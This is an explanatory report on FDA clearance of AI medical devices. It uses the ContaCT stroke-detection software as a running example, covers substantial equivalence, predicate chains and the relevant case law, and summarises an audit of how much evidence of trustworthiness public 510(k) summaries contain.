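# FDA clearance and the trustworthiness of AI medical devices: what clearance establishes and what public summaries report

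## How does an AI medical device reach the US market, and what can the public read about it?

An AI-enabled medical device has at least one function that relies on artificial intelligence or machine learning, and is often software alone. Some outline tumours on scans, while others pick out irregular heartbeats in an electrocardiogram or mark polyps during a colonoscopy. In the United States, companies generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell these devices. When FDA gives permission, it usually posts a short public summary that describes the device and the evidence for it. The company's full submission stays confidential, so a hospital or outside researcher who wants to know why FDA let a device onto the market has to start from the summary. Researchers who have audited these summaries report large gaps. How much the gaps matter depends partly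 on what FDA checked, which varies with the route the device took to market.

For example, ContaCT, a program from the San Francisco company Viz.ai, has been through two of the three routes. It looks for strokes in which a clot blocks one of the large arteries of the brain. Doctors can often remove such a clot, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. ContaCT analyses CT images and texts a stroke specialist when it finds a suspected blockage, while a radiologist reads the same scan as usual. When FDA announced its decision in February 2018, it limited the program to analysing images and said doctors should not use it in place of a full evaluation of the patient or rely on it alone for a diagnosis. The company's main evidence was a retrospective study, which used scans already on file and compared the program's performance on 300 CT images with that of two trained neuroradiologists.

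### Risk classes and routes

FDA does not review some health software. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exclusions Congress enacted in 2016. They cover software for hospital administration, general wellness and keeping patient records, as well as some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. FDA does regulate programs that analyse medical images, such as ContaCT.

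FDA sorts the devices it regulates by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Companies that make devices in any class must register with FDA, list their devices, run a quality system and report adverse events. The requirements they must meet before selling a device depend on its class. Most AI-enabled devices so far have been Class II.

A Class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA), the strictest route. The company must show that the device itself is safe and effective, often with evidence from clinical trials, and cannot rely on an older product. The first AI-enabled device to reach the US market, a system for re-checking Pap smears called PAPNET, did so through PMA in 1995, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a life-sciences consultancy.

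Most Class II devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, but does not have to prove safety and effectiveness from scratch.

When a device has no predicate, as was the case with ContaCT, the company can file a De Novo request if the device is a new kind and its risk is low or moderate. FDA grants the request if it concludes that its general rules for devices, with or without special controls written for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The grant creates a new device type, and later products can name the first one as their predicate. BioCentury's trade report on ContaCT, *AI software to detect strokes gets FDA clearance*, noted that the decision opened the 510(k) route to similar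 triage software. Many companies have used that route. FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, shows nine clearances between March and September 2025 alone under the product code that began with ContaCT. Viz.ai later put ContaCT itself, by then renamed Viz LVO, through the 510(k) process.

FDA clears a 510(k), grants a De Novo request and approves a PMA, and "authorised" is accurate for all three. FDA kept the terms distinct in the bulletin that launched its AI list, but journalists and companies often confuse them. BioCentury's report on ContaCT used "clearance" in its headline and "approved" in its first sentence, although the device had been neither cleared nor approved at that point. The confusion matters because "FDA-approved" suggests the strictest review, which only about one in a hundred AI-enabled devices has had.

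### The substantial-equivalence test

FDA's guidance on substantial equivalence presents the comparison as a flowchart. For example, a second company might write its own program for spotting blocked brain arteries and name ContaCT as its predicate.

The reviewer first checks that ContaCT can legally serve as a predicate, the earlier device with which a new one is compared. eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary*, the online text of the federal rule 21 CFR 807.92, allows comparison with a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976, one that FDA has moved down from Class III, or one that FDA has already found substantially equivalent to another device. A device with a De Novo grant also qualifies, and ContaCT has one. Because a cleared device can itself become a predicate, comparisons can form long chains.

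The reviewer then compares the two devices' intended uses, meaning what each company says its device is for, which patients it is for and who will use it. The wording may differ if the company can explain why the difference does not affect safety or effectiveness. A program that alerts a specialist to a suspicious scan has the same intended use as ContaCT. If a program instead ruled out a stroke without a doctor looking at the scan, its intended use would be different, and the company would need another predicate, a De Novo request or a PMA.

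If the uses match, the reviewer compares the devices' technology. The federal rule illustrates "technological characteristics" with examples from hardware: design, material, chemical composition, and energy source. Two image-analysis programs from different companies will rarely have the same design, because each company trains its own model on its own scans. How FDA treats differences therefore matters a good deal for AI-enabled devices.

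Different technology ends the comparison only if it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. For both ContaCT and the new device, a reviewer would want to know how many blockages the program misses, how often it raises a false alarm and how quickly the alert arrives. The comparison therefore goes on even if the two neural networks have little in common, though the answers may differ.

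The reviewer then examines the performance data to decide whether the company's test methods are acceptable and whether the results show that the new program is as safe and effective as ContaCT. For this kind of software, the data can be accuracy on stored scans, as they largely were for ContaCT. FDA can ask for clinical data, but this route generally does not require a new clinical trial (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). If the data satisfy the reviewer, FDA clears the program by sending the company a letter that declares the two devices substantially equivalent. Clearance establishes that the new program is as good as ContaCT, but does not independently establish how good either of them is.

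FDA usually decides on a 510(k) submission within 90 days, counting only its own review days. The full process from submission to clearance takes longer, with a median of 142 days for AI-enabled devices in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs.

### FDA's list of AI-enabled devices

FDA compiles its list of AI-enabled devices without applications from companies. It does this mainly by searching the summaries of authorised devices for AI-related terms from its own glossary, and by looking at how it has classified each device. The agency warns that the list is not comprehensive. A device whose summary never mentions AI can be left off, so when researchers use the list to audit "all" AI-enabled devices, the devices they study depend partly on how companies worded their summaries.

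The list also lags behind FDA's decisions. FDA leaves a device out until it has published the device's decision summary, and MedTech Dive, a trade publication that tracks the list, notes that FDA sometimes adds older devices too. This is why published totals disagree. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted 1,357 devices through 5 December 2025. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, downloaded the list in March 2026 and found 1,430 decisions dated up to the end of 2025. By their count, FDA authorised 331 AI-enabled devices in 2025, or about 28 a month, so the last weeks of December can account for only part of the difference of 73. Late additions probably account for much of the rest.

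The newest total is 1,614. IntuitionLabs says it comes from the 4 September 2026 update, which covers decisions up to 29 June, and Mesko reports the same number.

| | Decisions to end of 2025 (Lee and Youn) | List in September 2026 (Mesko) |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 1,430 | 1,614 |
| 510(k) | 1,376 (96.2%) | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | 37 (2.6%) | 40 (2.5%) |
| PMA | 17 (1.2%) | 21 (1.3%) |
| Radiology | 1,094 (76.5%) | 1,230 (76.2%) |
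| Cardiovascular | 136 (9.5%) | 154 (9.5%) |
| Neurology | 65 (4.5%) | 76 (4.7%) |
| All other specialties | 135 (9.4%) | 154 (9.5%) |

These are counts of authorisations, and the number of distinct products is smaller. When a company changes a device enough to need a new 510(k), the new version gets its own line. The MRI scanner uMR 680, for instance, appears in both July and September 2025. The specialties listed are those of the FDA panels responsible for the devices, not necessarily those of the departments that use them. Lee and Youn point out that an imaging-based triage tool counts as radiology even where emergency physicians or neurologists act on its alerts.

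Most of the growth in authorisations is recent. Lee and Youn found 42 in the two decades to 2015 and 792 from 2023 to 2025. Radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and then fell to 77.5%, as companies, particularly start-ups, brought in devices for other fields. In September 2026, Mesko found no authorised device that used generative AI or a large language model. In a future update, FDA plans to tag devices built on large general-purpose models, and it encourages companies to include the relevant information in their summaries.

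Since 16 November 2026, FDA (2026) has used "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its new public documents, so the wording of the list may soon look odd. The change was made under an executive order that replaces the term but keeps its meaning. Companies do not have to use the new term.

### Who writes the public documents

Each entry on the list links to FDA's database, where the information available depends on the device's route to market. For a 510(k), the company writes the summary of its own device, and FDA accepts amendments to the summary until it makes its decision.

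A company can also avoid writing a summary. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), a submission must contain either a 510(k) summary or a 510(k) statement. The statement, which has its own section in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), is a promise that if FDA clears the device, the company will send the safety and effectiveness information from its submission to anyone who asks in writing. The company will do so within 30 days, after removing patient identifiers, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In principle, a persistent reader could learn more from this information than from a summary, but FDA posts nothing about the evidence on its website. Because FDA has no summary to search for such a device, the device is likely to reach the AI list only through its classification.

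For a De Novo request, FDA staff write a decision summary that covers the evidence and the agency's reasoning, including the risks FDA identified, how it weighed them against the benefits, and the special controls that later devices of the type must meet. FDA therefore wrote the decision summary for ContaCT, while Viz.ai wrote the 510(k) summary for the same software under its new name. For a PMA, FDA publishes a summary of safety and effectiveness data, which is generally much longer than a 510(k) summary.

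The submission itself is much longer than the public summary. Some of its sections are one page long and others are 50 or more, according to FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*. FDA says on its list page that the public summaries leave out most of the information a company may submit. The agency does not routinely post submissions, but anyone can request a redacted copy of a cleared one under the Freedom of Information Act.

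### A 510(k) summary, heading by heading

The federal rule sets the headings of a 510(k) summary and requires enough detail for a reader to understand the basis for the finding of substantial equivalence. That is a narrower aim than letting the reader judge how well the device works. The summary for Viz LVO, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, is an example of how a company fills in the headings.

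The summary opens with the company's name, address and telephone number, a contact person and the date of the summary. It then gives the device's trade name, common name and classification, and identifies the predicate.

The device description comes next and must explain how the device functions, the scientific concepts behind it, and its significant physical and performance characteristics, at the level of detail one might find in "labeling or promotional material". Viz.ai describes Viz LVO as a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool" for hospital networks and trained clinicians. This means the software sends alerts but does not diagnose, and the usual reading of the scan continues in parallel. The company adds that the product combines software modules for detection and notification, and that FDA had earlier granted it a De Novo request under the name ContaCT. A company can meet the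 rule with a description like this without disclosing which scans it used to train the model.

Under intended use, the company names the disease or condition and, "where appropriate", the patients. Viz.ai also tells the specialist who receives an alert to talk to the treating physician before making decisions about care. It limits the software to the analysis of imaging data and warns against using it to make or confirm a diagnosis, in nearly the same words as FDA's 2018 announcement about ContaCT. Because reviewers compare intended use, a company has every reason to stay close to wording that FDA has already accepted.

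The company then compares its device's technology with the predicate's, often in a table with a column for each. If the technologies differ, the rule requires the company to summarize how they compare.

Test results come next, and only if FDA's decision also rested on performance data. The rule calls for a "brief discussion" of the nonclinical tests and another of the clinical tests, with a description of the test subjects "where applicable". The earlier De Novo record gives an example of what such a discussion can include for this software. According to Innolitics' extract of that record, ContaCT had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6% on the 300 scans. At those rates, the program would flag about 88 of 100 patients with a blocked artery and wrongly flag about 10 of 100 without one. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.2% to 92.5%, so the data were compatible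 with a program that misses almost one blockage in five. On a subset of 85 cases from two sites, Viz.ai also compared how long it took to notify a specialist about the scan with the software and under standard care. A hospital cannot tell from overall figures like these whether the program works equally well in older patients or on a different make of scanner.

The summary ends with the company's conclusion from the tests, which must be that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and performs at least as well.

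FDA issued this rule in 1992 and last amended it in 1994, a year before the first device on its AI list. The rule doesn't mention training data, accuracy in different groups of patients or monitoring after sale, so a company can leave these out of its summary and still comply with the listed requirements. However, a summary must also contain any other information that FDA reasonably considers necessary.

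## What does clearance establish, and what does it leave open?

When FDA clears a device, its reviewers have read the full submission and concluded that the device is as safe and effective as its predicate. A hospital considering buying the device usually wants to know whether it will help the hospital's own patients, which clearance only partly establishes.

### What FDA has checked

Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), who work at FDA, describe in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* what the agency looks for when a company submits AI software for medical images. Reviewers want an engineering description of the model, including its inputs, its architecture and how the company tuned it. This helps them decide how the company should test the device and whether its accuracy is likely to hold up on other scanners and patients. They also want the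 test patients to be different from the training patients, preferably from different clinical sites. If a company randomly splits one hospital's scans into a training set and a test set, both sets reflect the same scanners and local routines, so the test can make the model look more reliable than it would be elsewhere. When a doctor has to interpret the output, FDA generally also requires a reader study, which tests the device with the people who will use it.

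The article is advice to developers, so it is good evidence of what FDA wants to see but weaker evidence of what a typical cleared device's file contains.

A reviewer who finds too little evidence can put the submission on hold and ask for more. FDA's guidance on substantial equivalence, *The 510(k) Program* (2014), lets a company whose submission fails for lack of data resubmit with better data. If the device fails because of its intended use, or because its technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, it is automatically placed in Class III and the company has to use another route to market.

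Clearance also places the device in the same class as its predicate, with the same obligations. General controls apply to every device, and many Class II types also have special controls, such as performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after sale. A company has to test its device according to any special controls that apply, so a comparison with the predicate may not be enough.

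### What a buyer still does not know

The legal standard for clearance is that a device is "as safe and effective" as its predicate. A clearly superior program gets the same finding as one that only matches its predicate, so clearance does not show that a device is better.

Clearance also does not show that patients do better. Stroke-detection software can accurately find blocked arteries in stored scans without changing how many patients recover, for instance at a hospital where the specialist would have seen the scan just as quickly without it. *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, also distinguishes equivalence from better outcomes.

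Performance at a particular hospital is uncertain too, even if the company's study was sound. In its De Novo study, ContaCT had a sensitivity of 87.8% and a specificity of 89.6%. At a hospital where 500 of 1,000 scanned patients have a blocked artery, a program with that accuracy raises about 439 correct alerts and 52 false ones, so roughly nine in ten alerts are right. At a hospital where only 50 of 1,000 do, it raises about 44 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so fewer than a third are right. Staff at the second hospital might well start to ignore the program, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same at both. Sensitivity and specificity can also change if a hospital's patients differ from the test patients in other ways, as Petrick and colleagues warn.

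### What the law makes of clearance

Federal rules limit what companies can say about a clearance. Under 21 CFR 807.97, which FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* reproduces as of January 2025, clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". A company that uses its clearance to create an impression of official approval is misbranding the device, so advertising a cleared stroke program as "FDA-approved" risks breaking the law. In 1997, Congress repealed a ban on mentioning FDA approval in the labels and advertising of devices with a PMA, as FDA notes in its guide to labelling.

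The best-known legal account of clearance is the US Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr's Medtronic pacemaker failed in December 1990, allegedly requiring emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. FDA had cleared that lead in November 1982, within two months of Medtronic's notice. When Lohr sued under Florida law, Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the device blocked her claims, including one for negligent design of the lead.

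The Court rejected the argument. Federal law overrides a state's device requirements only where they differ from or add to a federal requirement, and the Court found that clearance had not required the lead to have any particular design. FDA had allowed Medtronic to sell the lead because it was equivalent to leads on the market before 1976. Quoting the lower court, the justices wrote that the process "is focused on equivalence, not safety". They noted that FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a PMA. They also cited FDA's letter to Medtronic, which warned that clearance was not official approval.

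Bexis (2017), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, argues that the Court described clearance as it worked in the 1980s. The argument is partisan but partly right. The Court's figures for review hours come from a 1987 congressional hearing. The lead in the case was a Class III device that had avoided a PMA through an exception for equivalents of older products, whereas most AI-enabled devices are Class II. Most importantly, Congress wrote a definition of substantial equivalence into the law in 1990, eight years after FDA cleared the lead. If a device's technology differs from the predicate's, the company must now submit information demonstrating that the device is as safe and effective as one legally on the market.

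FDA does consider safety in a 510(k) review. But the Court's underlying objection still applies, because a new device that matches a poor predicate can be just as poor.

Courts still treat clearance and premarket approval (PMA) differently. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a PMA bars state-law claims that challenge the safety or effectiveness of a device sold in the form FDA approved. A patient who blames an injury on a device's design is therefore generally in a better position to sue if the device was cleared than if it has a PMA.

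### The Institute of Medicine's report and FDA's reply

FDA later asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, to examine the 510(k) process. The institute's report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), found that Congress had meant the process in 1976 to be a temporary measure while FDA classified all the devices already on the market, but by 2011 it had become the main route.

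The committee concluded that the process could not become an evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device, according to an excerpt quoted by PolicyMed. Better reviewers or more data would not solve this, because the law required reviewers to judge equivalence. The Institute of Medicine recommended that FDA gather the information needed to design a replacement that would combine evidence from before and after sale in a single framework. MedCity News listed a modified De Novo process for Class II devices as one option.

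All 12 committee members agreed. Their chair, David Challoner, told Scientific American (*Common Medical Devices Not Adequately Tested for Safety or Efficacy, Report Says*) that "there's nothing in there about safety, efficacy or the public health". If he meant the whole statute, he overstated the point, because the preamble of the 1976 law states that its purpose is safety and effectiveness, and the 1990 definition uses both words. The committee's formal conclusion is more careful and harder to dispute. It criticizes the test, though, and a device that passes a weak test can still be safe and effective.

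FDA rejected the main recommendation the day the report came out, according to BioCentury's *FDA rejects IOM device recommendation* (2011). Jeffrey Shuren, who ran FDA's device centre, said the agency was open to other proposals but believed it should keep the 510(k) process. He also said many of the findings matched changes FDA was already making, according to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*. BioSpace's *FDA to Seek Public Comment on IOM Recommendations* reported FDA's point that a new framework for Class II devices might need action by Congress. The 2014 guidance explained the process in more detail but did not change the standard, which FDA still uses for nearly all the AI-enabled devices it authorises.

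### How gaps pass down a chain of predicates

Suppose a company tests the first stroke program of its kind on scans from two hospitals, with very few patients over 80. A second company shows that its program is equally accurate on a similar set of scans, and a third does the same using the second program as its predicate. FDA has now reviewed three programs with hardly any evidence of how they perform in patients over 80. A reviewer could ask for that evidence at any stage. But FDA says that in a 510(k) it generally relies in part on its earlier finding about the predicate, so if nobody asked for the evidence in the first review, later reviewers can easily fail to ask for it too.

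Petrick and colleagues explain that later submissions can also need less clinical testing, because tests of the software alone provide a benchmark for comparing devices. This saves time and money, but the evidence on how doctors work with a program may then come from an earlier model, built by another company on different data.

Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the chains of predicates behind AI-enabled devices that FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had a first-generation predicate without AI. In some haematology and radiology chains, the last predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. The researchers considered it a safety concern that the AI's task often changed along the chains, especially in radiology.

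The task can change from one device to the next because FDA defines intended use broadly, as a device's general purpose. A company can therefore sometimes name a different disease or group of patients and keep the same intended use. Each step may be reasonable, but the last device in a chain of clearances can do something quite different from the first.

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a similar pattern among devices from 2024. Those cleared through the 510(k) route relied on 141 different primary predicates, of which 50 were not AI-enabled. The count of 50 may be too high, because the researchers treated a predicate as AI-enabled only if it was on FDA's list, which is incomplete. Probably more important, 137 of the 141 predicates had themselves reached the market through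 a 510(k), and only four through De Novo. Nearly all the new devices were therefore compared with a device that FDA had also judged by comparing it with an earlier one.

A predicate without AI can be a reasonable choice. If both programs measure the volume of a heart chamber, a reviewer can check both against the same expert measurements. But an AI model learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, and it can fail on patients unlike those examples. A reviewer can learn little about that risk from the older program's years of safe use.

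Accuracy could also decline along a chain of predicates. For example, a stroke program might have a sensitivity of 90%, and reviewers might accept each new program if its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. If every company used the full allowance, sensitivity would fall to 80% after five generations. FDA has no such general rule, but a tolerance of this kind can arise in practice because small studies cannot detect small differences.

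| Program | Sensitivity | Blockages missed per 100 | Extra misses compared with its predicate | Extra misses compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10 | – | – |
| Generation 1 | 88% | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Generation 2 | 86% | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Generation 3 | 84% | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| Generation 4 | 82% | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Generation 5 | 80% | 20 | 2 | 10 |

The fifth program misses twice as many blockages as the original, although no reviewer saw a difference of more than two percentage points. A typical study would probably not reveal the problem, because with 150 stroke patients and a true sensitivity of 90%, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, too large to reliably distinguish 90% from 88%.

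This is a worst case, because companies want to advertise better accuracy than their competitors, and chance differences can raise accuracy as well as lower it. Special controls can also set requirements that stay the same however long the chain becomes. Muehlematter and colleagues looked at predicates, tasks and recalls rather than accuracy, so their study cannot show whether AI-enabled devices have become less accurate in this way. FDA could remove most of the risk by comparing each new program with the original, or with a fixed minimum, as well as with its immediate predicate.

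A device that its maker recalled voluntarily can still serve as a predicate. A footnote in FDA's 2014 guidance explains that the law excludes a predicate only if FDA removed it from the market on its own initiative or a court found it misbranded or adulterated. At a November 2011 hearing, published as the Senate HELP Committee's *Medical Devices* (2014), Senator Tom Harkin called it "absurd" to use dangerous recalled devices as predicates. His main example of the dangers of clearance was all-metal hip implants, which could shed metal particles into patients' tissue and blood. Companies had brought them to market through the 510(k) route, in many cases without clinical data. AARP's *Medical Devices*, a policy statement from the American organisation for older people, calls for a ban on recalled predicates.

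A complete ban would probably be too broad for software, because a recall can be a patch that fixes the fault. It would make more sense to require the new company to show that its device does not share the fault.

### The case for substantial equivalence

Defenders of the route can argue that it keeps the burden in proportion to the risk. All 168 AI-enabled devices that Almarie and colleagues counted in 2024 were Class II, and many of them assist a doctor who is looking at the same scan. A clinical trial for every new version of a program that outlines organs would be expensive and might prevent very little harm. Even Harkin wanted to keep the streamlined process for devices of truly moderate risk. The argument is weaker when a busy doctor is unlikely to catch what the program misses.

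The 510(k) route is also faster. Almarie and colleagues found that in 2024, the median time from submission to decision was 151 days for AI-enabled devices with a 510(k) and 372 days for those with a De Novo request. Some of the gap must arise because De Novo devices are new kinds of device, which are harder to review under any standard. Speed helps competition as well as patients. In 1982 testimony that the US Supreme Court cited in *Lohr*, FDA's commissioner defended the 510(k) process as a way to stop companies with older devices from enjoying a long monopoly.

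Another argument is that FDA can learn from experience with the predicate. FDA may accept more limited testing for types of device with a long record of safe use, and can ask for more if reports of harm accumulate. This argument works well for a scalpel but is much less convincing for AI, because the predicates are so new. The median predicate in the 2024 group had been on the market for 2.2 years, and the median AI-enabled predicate for 1.9 years. Experience with one model also transfers poorly to another, since two neural networks can have the same overall accuracy and fail on different patients.

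Reviewers can demand clinical data. In its guidance, FDA gives the example of a company that changes how its software analyses a patient's anatomy or physiology, and may then need to test the device on patients. But the law tells FDA to consider the least burdensome means of showing equivalence and to request only the minimum information that would support a finding. According to the guidance, FDA requests clinical data for under 10% of 510(k) submissions. That figure covers only one FDA office, not the one that then handled radiology, so the rate for AI-enabled devices could be quite different.

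The value of this power also depends on the people who use it. Shuren told Harkin's committee that FDA's own reviews in 2010 had found very high staff turnover, too little training for reviewers and inconsistent demands for data. Although these findings are old and Shuren described a long list of reforms, the findings still show that reviewers can apply the same legal standard with more or less care.

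The defence is strongest when a new device closely resembles a well-tested predicate that doctors have used for years. Many AI-enabled devices have a recent predicate that uses a different model and sometimes performs a different task. Clearance for these devices depends much more on how good the company's own test was.

### What De Novo and premarket approval add

In a De Novo review, FDA must judge a device's safety and effectiveness without relying on an earlier finding about a predicate. By law, FDA must make this judgment for the intended patients under the conditions of use on the label, and weigh probable benefit against probable harm. A De Novo grant is therefore a firmer basis for later comparisons.

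A PMA goes further because every device, not only the first of its type, needs its own evidence. FDA expects valid scientific evidence, which includes well-controlled studies but also well-documented case histories and reports of significant experience with a marketed device.

Neither route guarantees a trial of patient outcomes or a test at the hospital that buys the device. The FDA granted the De Novo request for ContaCT, the first device of its type, largely on evidence from stored scans, so a hospital that bought it would have had to find out for itself how often the alerts were right.

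## How much evidence of trustworthiness do the public summaries contain?

A hospital that wants to know more about a device than clearance establishes will usually turn to the public summary. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, an audit published in August, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) searched 1,105 of these summaries for evidence that the devices are trustworthy and found some in only 391. How much this result means depends on what they accepted as evidence and how well their search could find it.

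### Trust, trustworthiness and accuracy

Trust is a user's attitude toward a device, while trustworthiness is a property of the device. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) tie both to a "contract", their term for a particular thing people expect of an AI model. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can meet it. A stroke program could meet one contract, such as finding most blocked arteries, but fail to meet another, such as working about as well in women as in men.

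People can trust a device that doesn't deserve it. A doctor might trust a stroke program because its screens look polished. The doctor may be right, since companies with large budgets tend to produce both good screens and good models. Jacovi and Miller would still call this trust unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025), 18 experts, most based in Europe, agreed that only warranted trust in medical AI is worth promoting. They warned that marketing can raise trust without making a device more trustworthy.

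The same experts considered accuracy crucial in all five medical uses they examined, but accuracy is only part of trustworthiness. Suppose a program finds 93.5% of blockages in patients under 80, who make up four-fifths of the stroke patients in a test, but only 65% in older patients. Its overall sensitivity would be 87.8%, the same as ContaCT's in its De Novo study, and a hospital that saw only that figure would not know that the program performs worse in older patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, adds that good average accuracy can also hide doctors' over-reliance on a tool and failures that begin after installation.

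Some philosophers reject the idea of a trustworthy machine. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* argues that AI systems can be reliable but cannot be trustworthy. This disagreement matters little to a hospital, which needs to know whether it can rely on the device, and for which patients.

### The six FUTURE-AI principles

Salih and colleagues took their definition of trustworthiness from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for AI in healthcare. The guideline contains 30 recommended practices, most of them grouped under six principles. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) describes how 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on the guideline over two years of surveys, written comments and meetings. In the final vote, no recommendation drew more than 5% disagreement. The BMJ published the guideline in February 2025. Each principle requires different evidence, as a stroke program like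 ContaCT shows.

Fairness means that the program performs equally well for different groups of people. The company could show this by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately by sex, age and ethnic group. The guideline accepts that some differences may remain, provided the company reports them.

Universality means that the program works outside the place where its developers built it. Good evidence would be a test on scans from several hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The guideline also recommends checking the program at each hospital that adopts it, which a company cannot finish before it has customers.

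A device is robust if it stays accurate when its input varies. Patients move during scans, and hospitals own scanners of different ages and makes. To test robustness, the company could measure how far accuracy drops on blurred images or on images from an older machine.

Traceability means people can follow the program's history, from its training data to its daily use. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, places data provenance under traceability. Evidence could include a record of which hospitals' scans went into each version of the model, a log of the alerts it has sent and a schedule for retesting it.

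Usability means that clinicians can use the program safely and efficiently to achieve a clinical goal. The company might send alerts to stroke specialists during their normal work and measure how quickly they respond and how many alerts they overlook. Lekadir and colleagues also count clinical benefit as part of usability, so a randomised trial showing that patients recover better would be evidence of it too.

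Explainability means the program gives clinically meaningful information about the logic behind its output. For example, an alert could mark the artery that the program identifies as blocked. The guideline recommends testing whether such explanations are correct and how they affect users.

### FDA's own principles

In October 2021, FDA and the Canadian and UK regulators issued ten non-binding principles of Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP), which appear in full in MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), the UK regulator's version. Developers should:

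- draw on several kinds of expertise throughout the product's life;
- follow good software engineering and security practices;
- use data that represent the intended patients;
- keep training data independent of test data;
- use the best available methods to establish the correct answers for testing;
- fit the model to the data and the intended use;
- assess how well the human and the AI perform as a team;
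- test under clinically relevant conditions;
- give users clear, essential information;
- monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining them.

FDA's page *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* now refers readers to the version by IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, titled *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, describe the new principles as practically identical to the old ones.

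GMLP and FUTURE-AI overlap a good deal. Representative data and subgroup results in GMLP correspond to fairness in FUTURE-AI, independent test data to universality, and the human-AI team to usability. Salih and colleagues match traceability with GMLP's principle on information for users, but the principle on monitoring, which they leave out, is a closer fit. Explainability is less prominent in GMLP than in FUTURE-AI. The 2021 GMLP text includes the human interpretability of outputs, and under it users should learn the basis for decisions "when available", where the 2025 text has "to the extent possible".

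GMLP also has a different purpose from the audit. It describes how to develop a device and what to tell its users, but does not recommend that companies include any of this in the public summary. The federal rule on 510(k) summaries does not mention most of it. A company could therefore follow all ten principles and publish a summary with no evidence of any of them.

### How the audit worked

Salih and colleagues wrote a program that downloaded the summaries of AI-enabled devices from 2021 to 2025 and searched them for 19 keywords. The keywords included "fairness", "bias", "robustness", "usability", "repeatability", "traceability" and "explainability". For each match, the program recorded the page number.

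Seven researchers then read the matches in context and judged whether each was meaningful evidence or a passing mention. They had first read a sample of summaries to learn how companies phrase things, and they met weekly to settle doubtful cases. They gave each summary a yes or a no for each principle. For example, a yes for fairness required an analysis of subgroups, a strategy for reducing bias or a comparison of performance between populations. A yes for universality required validation across several cohorts, institutions or devices, or on external data.

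They then excluded 586 of the 1,105 summaries because these contained no evidence related to their criteria. All the percentages they report are shares of the remaining 519. The audit could not include devices whose makers filed a 510(k) statement, because those devices have no summary.

The researchers declare no conflicts of interest, but one of the audit's two supervisors, Karim Lekadir, led the work on FUTURE-AI. A team with no connection to that guideline might have chosen a different standard.

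### What the researchers found

The last column of the table adds the excluded summaries to the denominator, which Salih and colleagues did not do.

| Principle | Summaries with evidence | Share of the 519 included | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
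| Traceability | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

Robustness probably comes first because it is closest to the testing device companies have always done. Most of the robustness evidence concerned whether a device gives consistent results when someone repeats a measurement. To assess fairness, companies typically compared accuracy between patient groups but rarely used a formal measure of bias. The 18 summaries with evidence of explainability mostly described simple visualisations, such as a highlighted region of the image. Only five summaries used the word "explainability".

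Few summaries covered more than two principles:

| Principles with evidence | Summaries | Share of the 519 included | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 (714 with the excluded summaries) | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| One | 151 | 29.1% | 13.7% |
| Two | 112 | 21.6% | 10.1% |
| Three | 90 | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Four | 35 | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Five | 3 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| All six | 0 | 0% | 0% |

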